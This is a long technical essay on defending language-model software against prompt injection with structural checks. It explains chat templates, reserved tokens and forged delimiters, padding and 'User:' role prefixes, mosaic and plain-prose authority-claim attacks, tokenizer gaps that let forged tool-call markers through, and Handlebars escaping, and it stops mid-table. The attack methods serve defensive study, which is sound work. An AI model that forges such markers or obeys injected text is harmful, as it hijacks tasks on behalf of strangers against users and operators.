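# Structural checks against prompt injection: stopping a model when its input contains unusual delimiters, padding or role prefixes

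## How injected text reaches a model and what a structural check looks for

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. Someone places text in the model's input that makes it follow an instruction neither the software's operator nor its user gave. A structural check is one possible defence. It tests the input's form (its characters, markers and lengths), not its meaning. If the form is wrong, the software stops before the model can act on the text.

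The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes direct and indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types instructions that override the developer's. In an indirect injection, the attacker alters an outside resource, such as a web page or document, that the model reads while working for someone else. Suppose a public library runs an assistant that answers questions about opening hours. If a visitor gets it to answer everything in rhyme, against the library's instructions, the injection is direct. If a stranger puts the same request into an event listing, and the assistant fetches the listing for another visitor and starts rhyming, the injection is indirect.

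The indirect route matters most for agents, which are models that call tools to read mail, open web pages or make payments. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that tells the agent reading it to wire money to a bank account. Both routes exist because instructions and data reach the model through one channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one that allows SQL injection.

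### From a conversation to one stream of tokens

A person using a chatbot sees separate turns, but the model receives them as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the software joins all the messages of a conversation into one prompt, which the model processes in full every time, with no memory of earlier rounds. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) adds that deleting a turn from the sequence removes it from the conversation the model processes, and rewriting an earlier reply changes what the model treats as its own output.

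Before the messages are joined, each consists of a text and a role that names the speaker. OpenAI lists five roles in its guide to harmony, the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. "System" covers basic settings such as the current date, "developer" the instructions of whoever built the application, "user" the person's input, "assistant" the model's own output, and "tool" whatever a tool returns. When instructions conflict, the roles take priority in that order, from system down to tool. Web pages and emails normally arrive as tool messages, so in principle nothing in them can command the model, but in practice models often misjudge which role a text comes from.

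A chat template turns a list of messages into one text in a fixed format. Hugging Face's course material renders the same three-message exchange about a customer's order under two templates. The template of SmolLM2, a small open model, puts a start marker before each message, followed by the role name, the text and an end marker. It also adds a default system message, since the exchange had none. The template of Llama 3.2, from Meta, puts a separate marker at the start of the whole text, encloses each role name between two header markers and writes the date into the system message. Both templates end by opening an empty assistant message, which cues the model to reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows that even two models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, can use different markers, so a structural check needs a list of markers for each model.

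A tokenizer then converts the text into whole numbers. According to the notes to OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, a model receives only this sequence of numbers. The usual algorithm for building a tokenizer, described in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in sample text, gives that pair a new number, and repeats. The tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-2 had 50,000 of these merged pairs. It splits the word "Tokenization" into two pieces, numbered 30,642 and 1,634. Each number selects one row in a table of learned vectors, and the model computes with those vectors.

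GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, one more than the bytes and merges account for. The extra entry marks the end of a document in the training data. The software scans for the marker's exact characters and replaces them with the entry's number directly, without using merges. An entry that only the surrounding software should place is called a reserved token. Chat models have more reserved tokens. In the harmony format, token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates its header from its content, and 200007 closes it.

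The characters of a marker can therefore reach the model in two ways. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the start-of-message marker of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, as an example. Its twelve characters can become one reserved token or six ordinary tokens like those in any other text. Both versions decode to the same characters and look identical in the server's logs. With the reserved token, the model receives the vector used at every genuine message boundary in its later training, whereas with the six ordinary tokens it receives the vectors of punctuation and word fragments.

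Whoever runs the tokenizer decides whether a marker string becomes a reserved token or ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues describe the intended design, in which only the chat template can introduce reserved tokens and a marker inside a tool result is always encoded as ordinary text. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) reports that the tokenizers of open-weight models, by default, map the published marker strings back to reserved tokens wherever the strings occur, including in retrieved documents.

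### Three kinds of anomaly

A forged delimiter is text inside untrusted content that imitates a message boundary. A page of poetry with the exact characters of a model's end-of-message marker between two stanzas would be a harmless example. People who write about language models also have an innocent reason to type such strings. Hugging Face's guide to chat templates prints them repeatedly to teach developers how they work, and an assistant that fetched the guide to answer a programming question would set off the check. Even a request to print a marker can go wrong. Karpathy and Turgutlu recount asking GPT-4 to print the end-of-text string and getting back a question about which string they meant. They suspect that the service had converted the typed characters into the reserved token.

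Padding is a long run of spaces, blank lines, repeated characters or invisible characters that carry no meaning for a reader. It can push a sentence below the part of a message visible on the screen. Some padding is harmless. Converting a newsletter from a web page to plain text, for example, can easily leave sixty blank lines above its footer. Python code also contains runs of spaces, because indentation marks the structure of a program. Karpathy and Turgutlu note that GPT-2's tokenizer used a separate token for each of those spaces and that OpenAI fixed this in GPT-4's. A limit on padding should therefore count characters, because the same file could pass a token limit under one tokenizer and fail it under another. Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Persian spelling needs one inside many words, and many emoji are several symbols linked by invisible joiners.

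The third anomaly is the role prefix, a plain-text speaker label such as "User" or "System" followed by a colon at the start of a line. Harmless text can also contain these labels. An interview transcript or a pasted support chat will contain dozens, and a computer's specification sheet may well have a line that begins with "System:". Ye and colleagues recall that around 2020, when models simply continued the text they received, people wrote "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to get an answer. ChatGPT formalized this practice with markers that the software inserts and users cannot change, but tutorials from before then still contain the old labels.

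### The check as a procedure

The check works on messages before the chat template joins them. Each message has a role, a text and an origin. The software around the model records the origin, which is where the text came from, such as "body of an email from an outside address". The operator decides which origins the check covers. Emails, web pages, files and other tool results are the obvious ones.

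Write *t* for the text of a message, *C* for the set of the model's reserved tokens, and *E(t)* for the tokens that the tokenizer produces from *t* when it recognises marker strings. The check fires if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. *E(t)* contains a member of *C*.
2. Some line of *t* matches a pattern on a list of role prefixes.
3. The longest run of filler in *t* exceeds *k* characters, or *t* contains more than *j* invisible characters.

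The order of operations matters because, once the template has run, the stream contains genuine markers, and a forged marker that the tokenizer has converted has the same number as a genuine one. The software can then tell them apart only if it has a record of where each piece of text came from. If the server encodes all message content as ordinary text, the resulting tokens contain no reserved entries and condition 1 never holds. The software therefore has to tokenize the text a second time, only for this check, with marker recognition switched on. Yang and colleagues call an encoder unforgeable when *E(t)* and *C* have no member in common for any text an attacker might choose. Condition 1 tests for the same overlap in one text at a time.

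Take a user who asks when the book club meets. The assistant calls a mail tool, which returns one short email. Email is convenient here because, as Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, point out, the sender's address comes in a typed field of its own, whereas planted instructions come as free text in places like the body. The software can copy the sender field into the origin record and test the rest. (An attacker can of course write from an address of their own, so the field records where a message came from and is no proof of good intentions.)

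The record for this email lists its role as tool and its origin as an address that is not among the user's contacts. The body begins with the group's meeting time, Thursday at seven. Forty blank lines follow, then a line that starts with "User:" and contains a request for a reply in rhyme. Condition 1 does not hold, since no part of the body becomes a reserved token. Condition 2 holds because of the last line, and condition 3 holds with *k* at 20. The check fires, the model never receives the email, and the user sees a notice that a message of unusual form has arrived from this address.

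If the email had no blank lines or prefix and asked for rhyme in an ordinary sentence, it would meet none of the conditions and the request would go through. A structural check can't catch such a request, and Yang and colleagues concede that their tokenizer-level defence has the same limitation. A club member who pastes in an old chat log, however, triggers condition 2 despite doing nothing wrong.

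### What the software can do when the check fires

Besides stopping the model, the software can strip the offending characters, mask them with a placeholder, escape them (swap them for lookalike characters that the tokenizer does not recognise), re-encode them as ordinary text, or pass the message on with a warning. Working systems combine these methods. *SPILLWAY*, a defence for tool-using agents, deletes forged role headers, replaces a forged turn and the text inside it with a placeholder, and keeps some of what it removes as evidence for later decisions.

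Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose under some of these options when the text is harmless. They built 200 test items in which a user message contains a block of the model's own markers, and the model has to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or rewrite the block with the markers redacted. The table gives average accuracy over five open-weight models.

| Response | What the model receives | Accuracy in the test by Yang and colleagues |
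|---|---|---|
| No defence | The markers as reserved tokens | 8.5% |
| Strip | The text without the markers | 2.2% |
| Mask | A placeholder for each marker | 23.0% |
| Escape | Lookalike characters | 24.1% |
| Re-encode | Every character, as ordinary tokens | 59.9% |
| Pass on with a warning | The full text and a note about its form | not tested |
| Stop | Nothing from this message | not tested |

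The undefended score is low because a model that copies a marker produces the token that ends its own turn. On exact copying, stripping, masking and escaping all scored zero, while re-encoding scored 74.0 percent. On redaction, a placeholder scored slightly higher than the original characters, at 50.0 percent against 41.6 percent. On ordinary tasks without markers, all the conditions scored near 89 percent, within about half a point of each other. The test blocks are synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often text with markers appears in real work.

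Every response except stopping passes some input to the model and lets the task continue. Stopping gives stronger assurance, since a message that never reaches the model cannot influence its answer, but it discards the meeting time along with the request for rhyme. It also lets strangers interfere, because a marker planted on a popular web page would halt every assistant that fetched the page and ran the check. NIST classes attacks that deny other people the use of a system as availability breakdowns. Re-encoding does nothing about padding or role prefixes, which are already ordinary text.

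Developers disagree on what should happen by default when input contains the text of a reserved token. OpenAI's tiktoken library can stop with an error. Code published by PyTorch, the machine-learning library, uses settings that suppress this error and encode the characters as regular text, according to a comment in the code.

### Exact tests, fuzzy tests and error rates

Condition 1 is exact and needs no threshold, because a text either produces one of the model's reserved tokens or does not. Each model has a short list of these tokens (between 4 and 13 appear in the templates of the five models that Yang and colleagues tested), and the check is only as accurate as that list. Yang and colleagues compiled theirs by running sample conversations through each template and recording which reserved tokens came out, which is safer than trusting the labels in a configuration file.

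Lookalikes, strings that resemble a marker but differ in a letter, a space or a character width, fall outside the exact test. When Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variants of marker strings, 27.3 percent still produced a reserved token under default settings. The rest would pass condition 1, but Edelman and colleagues find that imitation markers made of ordinary tokens often fool current models. Catching them requires a measure of resemblance and a threshold that someone has to choose. Padding also requires chosen thresholds, *k* and *j*. A check can match each role prefix pattern exactly, but the list of patterns has no natural end. Ye and colleagues alone tried 212 ways of claiming a role in words.

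The attack success rate, one of three measures of how well a defence works, is the share of injection attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. Experimenters count success differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues look for a particular string in the model's output. Zhan and colleagues require a call to the attacker's tool in the model's next output. Lim and colleagues count only actions that were carried out, because a call that a defence blocked can still show up in the transcript. Edelman and colleagues also measure how often the model performs the same task when the user asks for it directly, because a model that refuses half of all requests, whoever makes them, would otherwise look resistant to injection.

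The other two measures describe the check itself:

- False positive rate = harmless inputs that the check flags ÷ all harmless inputs.
- False negative rate = injected inputs that the check misses ÷ all injected inputs.

A low false positive rate can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 harmless messages and 20 injected ones, and the check has a false positive rate of 1 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent. It raises 100 false alarms and 18 true ones, so about 15 percent of its alarms are real, and it misses two injections. If the model obeys 30 percent of the injections the check misses, the whole system's attack success rate is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percent. This estimate holds only while attackers keep writing the same kind of text. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. To evade a structural check, the attacker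 may only need to leave out the delimiters, padding and role prefixes.

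## Security arguments for checking form and origin, and the replies

The case for structural checks borrows from older branches of computer security. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier systems that carried commands and data on one channel let outsiders forge commands. Engineers cured them by changing the structure, after attempts to recognise hostile input had fallen short.
2. A program should act on outside input only after confirming that all of it belongs to a language the designers defined.
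3. No filter can reliably judge a text by its meaning.
4. A language model receives instructions and data on one channel.
5. Therefore the software around the model should test the form and origin of its input, and stop when either is wrong.

Hardly anyone disputes the fourth premise. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP. Fogel blamed prompt injection on the single token sequence, in which no reliable mechanism enforces different levels of privilege. The other three premises hold up well in the fields they come from, but they are somewhat weaker when applied to language models.

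### How older systems separated control from data

In the 1960s, AT&T's telephone network used a 2,600-hertz tone as a control signal, on the same lines that carried voices. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the same tone and could be used to get free calls. AT&T sometimes changed the tones, made them more complex or tried to keep them secret, but a caller could still send any sound down the line. The trick stopped working when Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, moved control signals to a channel that callers could not reach. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses this history only as an analogy and makes no claim about why engineers designed the new system.

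The pattern recurred several times in software. The table combines Narisetty and colleagues' account with *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team.

| Weakness | How data became a command | Partial defence | Structural cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Input too long for its space in memory overwrote the address of the next instruction | Antivirus signatures for known attack code | Memory that cannot run as code, and languages that check every write |
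| SQL injection | A quotation mark in a form field ended a text value early | A firewall that blocks suspicious requests | Parameterized queries |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text contained markup that browsers ran as a program | The same kind of firewall | Escaping text before it enters the page |

SQL, the language of database queries, has the cleanest cure. Suppose a library's website tells visitors where to find an author's books. A careless program pastes whatever name the visitor types into the text of the query:

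`SELECT shelf FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'`

The database takes the second quotation mark as the end of the name, tries to read "Brien" as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker who chose the characters after the mark carefully could add a command of their own. A parameterized query sends the command and the name separately:

`SELECT shelf FROM books WHERE author = ?`

`value: O'Brien`

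The database works out the structure of the command before a name fills the place marked by the question mark. It can then only compare the name with the entries in the author column, whatever characters the name contains. Nobody has to decide whether a name looks malicious, and readers can still search for O'Brien. A firewall that refused every name with a quotation mark would also prevent the attack, but it would block searches for O'Brien too.

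Narisetty and colleagues conclude that "detection lost and structure won", which supports keeping instructions and data apart more than it supports inspecting input. Stopping at a forged marker is like using a firewall that refuses quotation marks to prevent SQL injection, and re-encoding the marker as ordinary text is like escaping. Only a design with separate routes for instructions and data is like a parameterized query. Inspection does have some successes, though. For programs that pass outside input to a command shell, CERT.at recommends avoiding the shell where possible and otherwise allowing only a short list of safe characters, and it advises against trying to escape all the dangerous ones.

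Structural fixes also took time. According to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), researchers knew of buffer overflows by 1972 and needed roughly three decades of layered defences to contain them. These included guard values that reveal an overwritten address (1998) and processors that block data from running as code (2003). Attackers then learned to assemble programs from fragments of code already in memory, which CERT.at describes as a way around the processor defence.

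### Recognising the whole input before acting on it

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, turned such experience into a design rule called language-theoretic security. Under this rule, designers treat the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that a grammar defines. A parser built from that grammar reads each input first, and the rest of the program acts only on input that the parser accepts in full. Programmers more often scatter small checks through the code, so each later step relies on unenforced assumptions about the data.

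Their own tool, Dejector, applies the rule to databases. It starts from a set of queries known to be good and keeps only the SQL grammar rules needed to produce them. In the library example, a query with any author's name in the right place passes. If the text entered as the name also contains a second command, the query has a different structure and Dejector rejects it, even though it is valid SQL.

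The theory also ranks languages by how much computing power it takes to recognise them. Regular languages rank lowest, because a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise them in one pass. No program can always tell whether a string belongs to one of the languages at the top. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to use the lowest-ranked language the task allows. If a tokenizer looks for a finite list of exact strings, the texts that contain none of them form a regular language, so software can check for forged markers quickly and without error. Sassaman and colleagues make the same point about the placeholders in C's text-formatting functions, which attackers once used to read and overwrite memory. The placeholders follow a regular pattern, so a program can easily accept only input without them.

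A parser protects a system only if the component behind it reads the input the same way. Sassaman and colleagues describe an attack on the certificates that prove a website's identity. The issuing authority read the site's full name and found a domain that the applicant controlled. Some browsers stopped reading at a null character in the middle, which left only the name of a payment company. Dejector avoids such mismatches by reusing the database's own parser. A check for forged markers likewise has to use the model's own tokenizer, because a separate list of exact spellings would miss altered markers that the tokenizer still converts to reserved tokens.

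Sassaman and colleagues argue that systems whose valid inputs no simple parser can recognise "cannot in practice be made secure". An email assistant is such a system, since it has to accept any sentence a correspondent might write. Software can fully recognise only the parts of an input that have a fixed form. In an event listing, it can require that the date field contains a date, that the title stays under 80 characters and that no field contains a marker. But the description is free prose, so it can still contain an instruction.

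### The limits of filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters which judge meaning have limits that better training cannot remove. They define censorship as any rule that restricts a model's input or output text. Semantic rules depend on what the text means, and syntactic rules depend on whether it contains a given pattern.

One of their arguments rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour falls within a permitted set, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The usual proof is by contradiction. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever print a forbidden word. For any program A that prints nothing, we can write a program B that runs A and prints the word once A has finished. B prints the word exactly when A finishes, so the filter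 could be used to determine whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the filter cannot exist.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that semantic filtering is undecidable in general, because models accept programs and step-by-step instructions as input. They add that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, where inputs and memory are finite. Even where it applies, the theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program, so a filter could still be right about nearly all of them and stop the model whenever it is unsure.

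Their next result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code its user describes, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden in coded form if the reader can decode it. If some outputs are permitted and others are not, a code exists that turns certain forbidden texts into permitted ones. Nothing in a permitted text shows whether the reader holds the key to such a code, so a filter would have to forbid that text too. The only consistent rules are therefore to permit everything or to permit nothing. Even a model restricted to two replies, such as "yes" and "no", could spell out a forbidden document one bit at a time.

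A less exotic method, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, is to assemble forbidden content from permitted parts. A user asks for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and joins them afterwards. Each part has an innocent use, and the filter checks only one at a time, so neither it nor a syntactic rule detects the malicious program.

These results apply only partly to prompt injection. Glukhov and colleagues state that their proof about codes concerns outputs and does not show that filtering inputs is impossible. The proof also relies on a reader who wants the forbidden text and knows the code. The victim of an indirect injection does not want that text, so the model has to do the decoding. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injection attacks along nine dimensions, notes that encoding an instruction does not guarantee a bypass. A system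 may reject the strange-looking text yet mistake a plainly worded instruction for an authorised one. Mosaics apply more readily to prompt injection. One email to the library's assistant could say that "the usual greeting" means a rhyme, and another, a week later, could ask for the usual greeting. If the assistant keeps both in memory, it may reply in verse, although neither email has an unusual form.

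Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, later proved that, for some models, no input filter much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a puzzle containing a harmful request in the random choices behind an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the request, but the faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof uses a model specially built to look for these puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that its behavior may be contrived, but they point out that attacks on cryptographic systems have often started as contrived examples.

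The theorem covers every fast filter, including one that looks only at form, so the third premise gives structural checks no advantage in deciding whether a prompt is harmful. Their advantage comes from solving an easier problem. Software can determine exactly whether a text contains a reserved token, though knowing this helps little in predicting what the text will make a model do.

### Why the SQL cure does not carry over

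The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known objection to the historical argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. A database engine treats commands and values differently, so a parameterized query can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training it to prefer instructions, or marking the data for it, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can always trick into using its privileges for them. The article advises developers to make such tricks less likely and less damaging, and to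 avoid language models where the remaining risk is too high.

Defenders of structural checks can reply that although English has no grammar for separating commands from data, a chat template does. It has a small set of markers in a fixed order, and software can guarantee that an email adds no markers. They are right about the boundaries, but a chat template's boundaries are only one influence on a model's prediction, whereas a database engine has to follow the boundaries in SQL. *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, quotes Ye and colleagues as saying that role tags were "a formatting trick that became the security architecture". In the earlier essay, Schneier considers it a feature that data can change how these models work, but he expects that a researcher will someday find a way to separate data from commands.

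Pant and colleagues put part of the objection into mathematics. They ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the vectors inside a model. If both kinds are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible test still misjudges 5 percent of cases. For the vectors that enter the model, some overlap is certain, since the word "the" has the same vector in an operator's instruction and in a stranger's email. Deeper in the model each vector also reflects the surrounding text, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving one. How large it is in practice is a question for experiments.

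Pant and colleagues point out that the result does not apply to mechanisms outside the model. Software that records a message's origin on arrival does not have to infer it, because the mail server has already reported it. This is a stronger argument for checking origin than the comparison with SQL, provided the software itself acts on the record. If it only writes the origin into the prompt, the model has to interpret that text too.

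### Injections in plain prose

An attacker can also leave the markers out. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the dangerous cases will increasingly look like ordinary correspondence. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The sentence contains no odd characters and arguably no command. Whether it is an attack depends on whether the approval is real, which can't be determined from the email.

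To test this, they generated 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in one clause. In one pair, the first version says that company policy has authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta told the versions apart about as well as random guessing would. The test is hard for software that sees only the email, because whether the claim of authority is false depends on what the user has allowed. In a separate experiment, an automated attacker that kept adjusting such claims succeeded against an email assistant in 96.7 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent for a fixed set of attacks.

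Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer an informal impossibility argument. For any fixed rule, an attacker can describe circumstances in which the forbidden action would be appropriate. If the rule makes an exception for those circumstances, the attacker can fake them, and if it doesn't, it blocks people who are really in them. A structural check avoids this problem only for markers, since no circumstances entitle an outside email to open a message in the system's name, and it doesn't help with the refund.

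Defenders can accept all of this and still run the check as one layer among several, as they do with protections against buffer overflows. Its value then depends on how much less effective attacks become when they have to be written in plain prose. If a forged marker makes a model much more likely to follow injected instructions, removing it prevents attacks that would otherwise succeed. If prose works equally well, attackers will switch to it, and the check will stop few besides the careless ones.

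David C also warns against deny-lists, which block content known to be bad. Attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways, so a list of suspicious phrases will always be incomplete. The warning applies to the check's list of role prefixes but not to its short list of reserved tokens.

### Fail-safe defaults and the right to halt a service

Stopping when something looks wrong is an old idea in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists fail-safe defaults as a design principle and traces the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. A system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, because the designers of a large system will overlook some cases. Mistakes are also found sooner, because people who are wrongly refused will complain, whereas a rule that wrongly lets someone in may go unnoticed.

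By this standard, a check that looks for markers, prefixes and padding has the wrong default, because it admits every message in which it finds nothing. A marker missing from its list gets through unnoticed. A version closer to the principle would also hold back messages without a recorded origin, messages the tokenizer fails to process, and values that do not fit their field. Free text cannot have such a default, because nobody can list the permitted sentences in advance.

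The principle also assumes that refusal is safe, a hypothesis that the computer scientist Massacci, of the University of Trento, identifies and questions. The hypothesis is usually reasonable for a locked file, but an assistant that withholds a message about a burst pipe does harm by stopping. Worse, a stranger can plant a marker to cause such harm on purpose, and this works against the best-protected assistants because they are the ones that check for markers.

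Operators can limit the damage by blocking only the suspicious content. Suppose an assistant reads twelve event listings and one contains a forged marker. If the marker halts the whole service, one stranger can shut it down for everybody. If the software drops only that listing and tells the user, the user still gets the other eleven. However, a rival could remove an event from the assistant's answers by posting a comment with a forged marker under its listing. Dropping only the comment would prevent this, but the software would then need to know the origin of each part of the page, which many web pages don't record.

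Repairing the text keeps the service running but creates risks. The internet's early designers followed Postel's law: "be liberal in what you accept from others". Sassaman and colleagues argue that this tolerance sacrificed security, because different programs interpreted the same faulty message differently. Deleting a marker can also join the characters on either side into a new one, so the software has to check the result again.

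Whether to stop or let a flagged message through depends on how much harm a successful attack would do compared with losing a harmless message. In the earlier example, about 15 percent of alarms were real. If the model would follow 30 percent of the injected messages behind them, letting a flagged message through carries a 4.5 percent chance of a successful attack, while stopping it carries an 85 percent chance of losing a harmless message. Stopping is then better if a successful attack does more than about 19 times as much harm as losing a harmless message. If repairing the text lowers the 30 percent to 10 percent, that threshold rises to about 57 times. For an assistant that can make payments, the ratio may well exceed both thresholds. For one that only summarises newsletters, it probably exceeds neither, so the assistant should repair the text and continue.

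### Harmless text about chat formats

A programmer who asks an assistant to explain a chat template needs it to read the template's markers, but a check that stops the model at those markers would block the request. CERT.at traces this problem to the difference between quoting a sentence and saying it. Its essay gives the example of someone dictating the manual for a dictation program. When they dictate the words "delete last word", the program should write them down, but it treats them as a command. Software that looks for injected instructions by meaning has the same difficulty. *DataSentinel* (2025), which presents a detector of that kind, acknowledges that it may flag harmless instructions inside a document. Many documents, such as recipes, consist mostly of instructions.

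Database developers made the quotation mark in names like O'Brien harmless, so nobody had to ban it. Re-encoding does something similar for markers, so operators who control the tokenizer have much less reason to stop the model when its input quotes one. Operators who rent a model from another company often do not control the tokenizer, and may have to choose between stopping the model and altering the text.

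Re-encoding protects models less reliably than escaping protects databases. A properly escaped name is never run as a command, but models often treat imitation markers made of ordinary tokens as real ones, as Edelman and colleagues found. There is thus still a case for stopping after re-encoding, and the marker's origin can help to decide when. A marker that users paste into their own question is probably a quotation, but one in an email from an unknown sender to an assistant that handles invoices has few innocent explanations. A rule that re-encodes everything, and stops the model only when the marker comes from an outside source and the assistant can take consequential actions, would avoid interrupting most programmers. It would still stop the model wrongly when a programmer asks such an assistant to read a web tutorial that contains these markers.

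### What a passed check guarantees

The premises support a narrower conclusion than intended. If the check uses the model's own tokenizer and a complete list of reserved tokens, and runs on all outside text, no outsider can create a message boundary with the chat template's tokens. This guarantee does not require judging what the text means, but it does not cover lookalike markers, role prefixes or padding.

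Harmful text can also pass the check. The refund request with its false approval passes, and so do both emails about the usual greeting. Software should therefore never give a message more authority because it has passed. David C advises developers to put more of their effort into ordinary, deterministic software that limits what the system can do, so that an email from a stranger cannot trigger a payment, however well-formed it is.

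## What deployed software lets through and what real injections look like

Most developers use a tokenizer, model server and prompt-template engine written by someone else, and the settings of these components determine whether a forged marker works. Audits of the components show which markers could reach a model. Collections of real injections give some idea of how often attackers forge markers, although few collectors set out to measure this.

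### Tokenizers and model servers

Zhan and colleagues examined how common tools handle marker strings in ordinary text. In version 0.11.0 of vLLM, an open-source server for language models, all six chat and tool markers they tried reached the model as reserved tokens, whether they came from a user's message or a tool result. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option, `split_special_tokens`, that re-encodes marker strings as ordinary text. OpenAI's tiktoken can reject the text instead, using the `disallowed_special` setting. The same event listing could therefore let a stranger insert a working message boundary on one server and cause an error on another.

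Both settings cover only some of the markers. A tokenizer's configuration labels each added vocabulary entry as special or not special, and the settings ignore entries labeled not special. On Qwen3-8B, these include the markers that open and close tool calls and tool results. The chat template places these markers around whatever a tool returns, so they function as reserved tokens, but the Hugging Face option keeps each one as a single token and gives no warning. Forged markers can therefore end a tool result early and open a false one. A likely reason for the label is that software often drops special tokens when it decodes a model's output, while an agent's software has to find the tool calls there.

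To find out how common the gap is, Zhan and colleagues took the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on the Hugging Face Hub whose tokenizer loaded without custom code and came with a chat template. For each model, they encoded the string of every added token with the option off and then on. If the string stayed a single token both times, the option had missed it. They then checked that the token appeared in the finished prompt when, and only when, a message contained the string.

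The 400 models share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 models, the option misses at least one marker for tool calls, tool results or reasoning. The number missed ranges from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. The option misses 13 of these markers in DeepSeek-V3.1, 10 in GLM-4.5 and 6 in the Qwen3 models, but none in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. It also misses a role marker in four models.

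The census counts popular downloaded models, which are only a rough guide to what companies run. It does not measure how many operators switch the option on or clean their input in some other way. It also leaves out models that companies offer only through their own servers, whose tokenizers outsiders cannot inspect. A marker that gets through does not always change what the model does, and re-encoding reduces attack success much more in some models than in others.

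A structural check that takes its list of reserved tokens from the "special" labels will have the same gap as the option. Yang and colleagues used sample conversations instead of the labels, but such conversations reveal the tool markers only if they contain tool calls.

A developer might try to close the gap in the tokenizer by calling the underlying merge algorithm directly, which skips the search for marker strings. Zhan and colleagues found that this also skips text preparation steps, so leading spaces disappear, some accents are lost and an emoji produces no tokens. The fault is easy to overlook because the marker strings a developer would test with come out correctly. Zhan and colleagues' encoder processes trusted and untrusted text separately and skips only the marker search for untrusted text. A few tokenizers, such as Kimi-K2's, need a further step because their tool markers are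 part of the basic vocabulary.

They also ran this encoder on harmless tool outputs from two benchmarks, 545 from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent. It changed no tokens, so none of the outputs contained a marker string, and an exact check for markers would have raised no false alarms. However, even 562 independent outputs without an alarm would be compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.5 percent, and these outputs come from a handful of simulated applications.

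### Templates that escape for the wrong reader

Before text reaches the tokenizer, many applications insert it into a prompt template. Handlebars, a template engine that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit supports, comes from web development and offers two kinds of slot:

`Summarise this event: {{listing}}`

`Summarise this event: {{{listing}}}`

When a template uses double braces, Handlebars replaces characters that have a function in web pages, such as angle brackets and quotation marks, with harmless codes. Triple braces insert the text unchanged. The Handlebars documentation presents double braces as the safe default. Rashidi (2026) asked in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* whether this default also protects a prompt.

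Rashidi first tested, without using a model, which role markers pass through the double-brace slot unchanged. The attack texts covered six families of role markers, plus a seventh condition with a bare instruction and no markers. The survival rate is the share of a family's marker types that come out unchanged. The table gives these rates alongside attack success on GPT-4o mini, one of the models Rashidi tested later. An attack succeeded if the model abandoned its task and printed a code word.

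| Family | Characters that form the markers | Survival rate | Success with triple braces | Success with double braces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | None | n/a | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | Hash signs | 1.00 | 88% | 88% |
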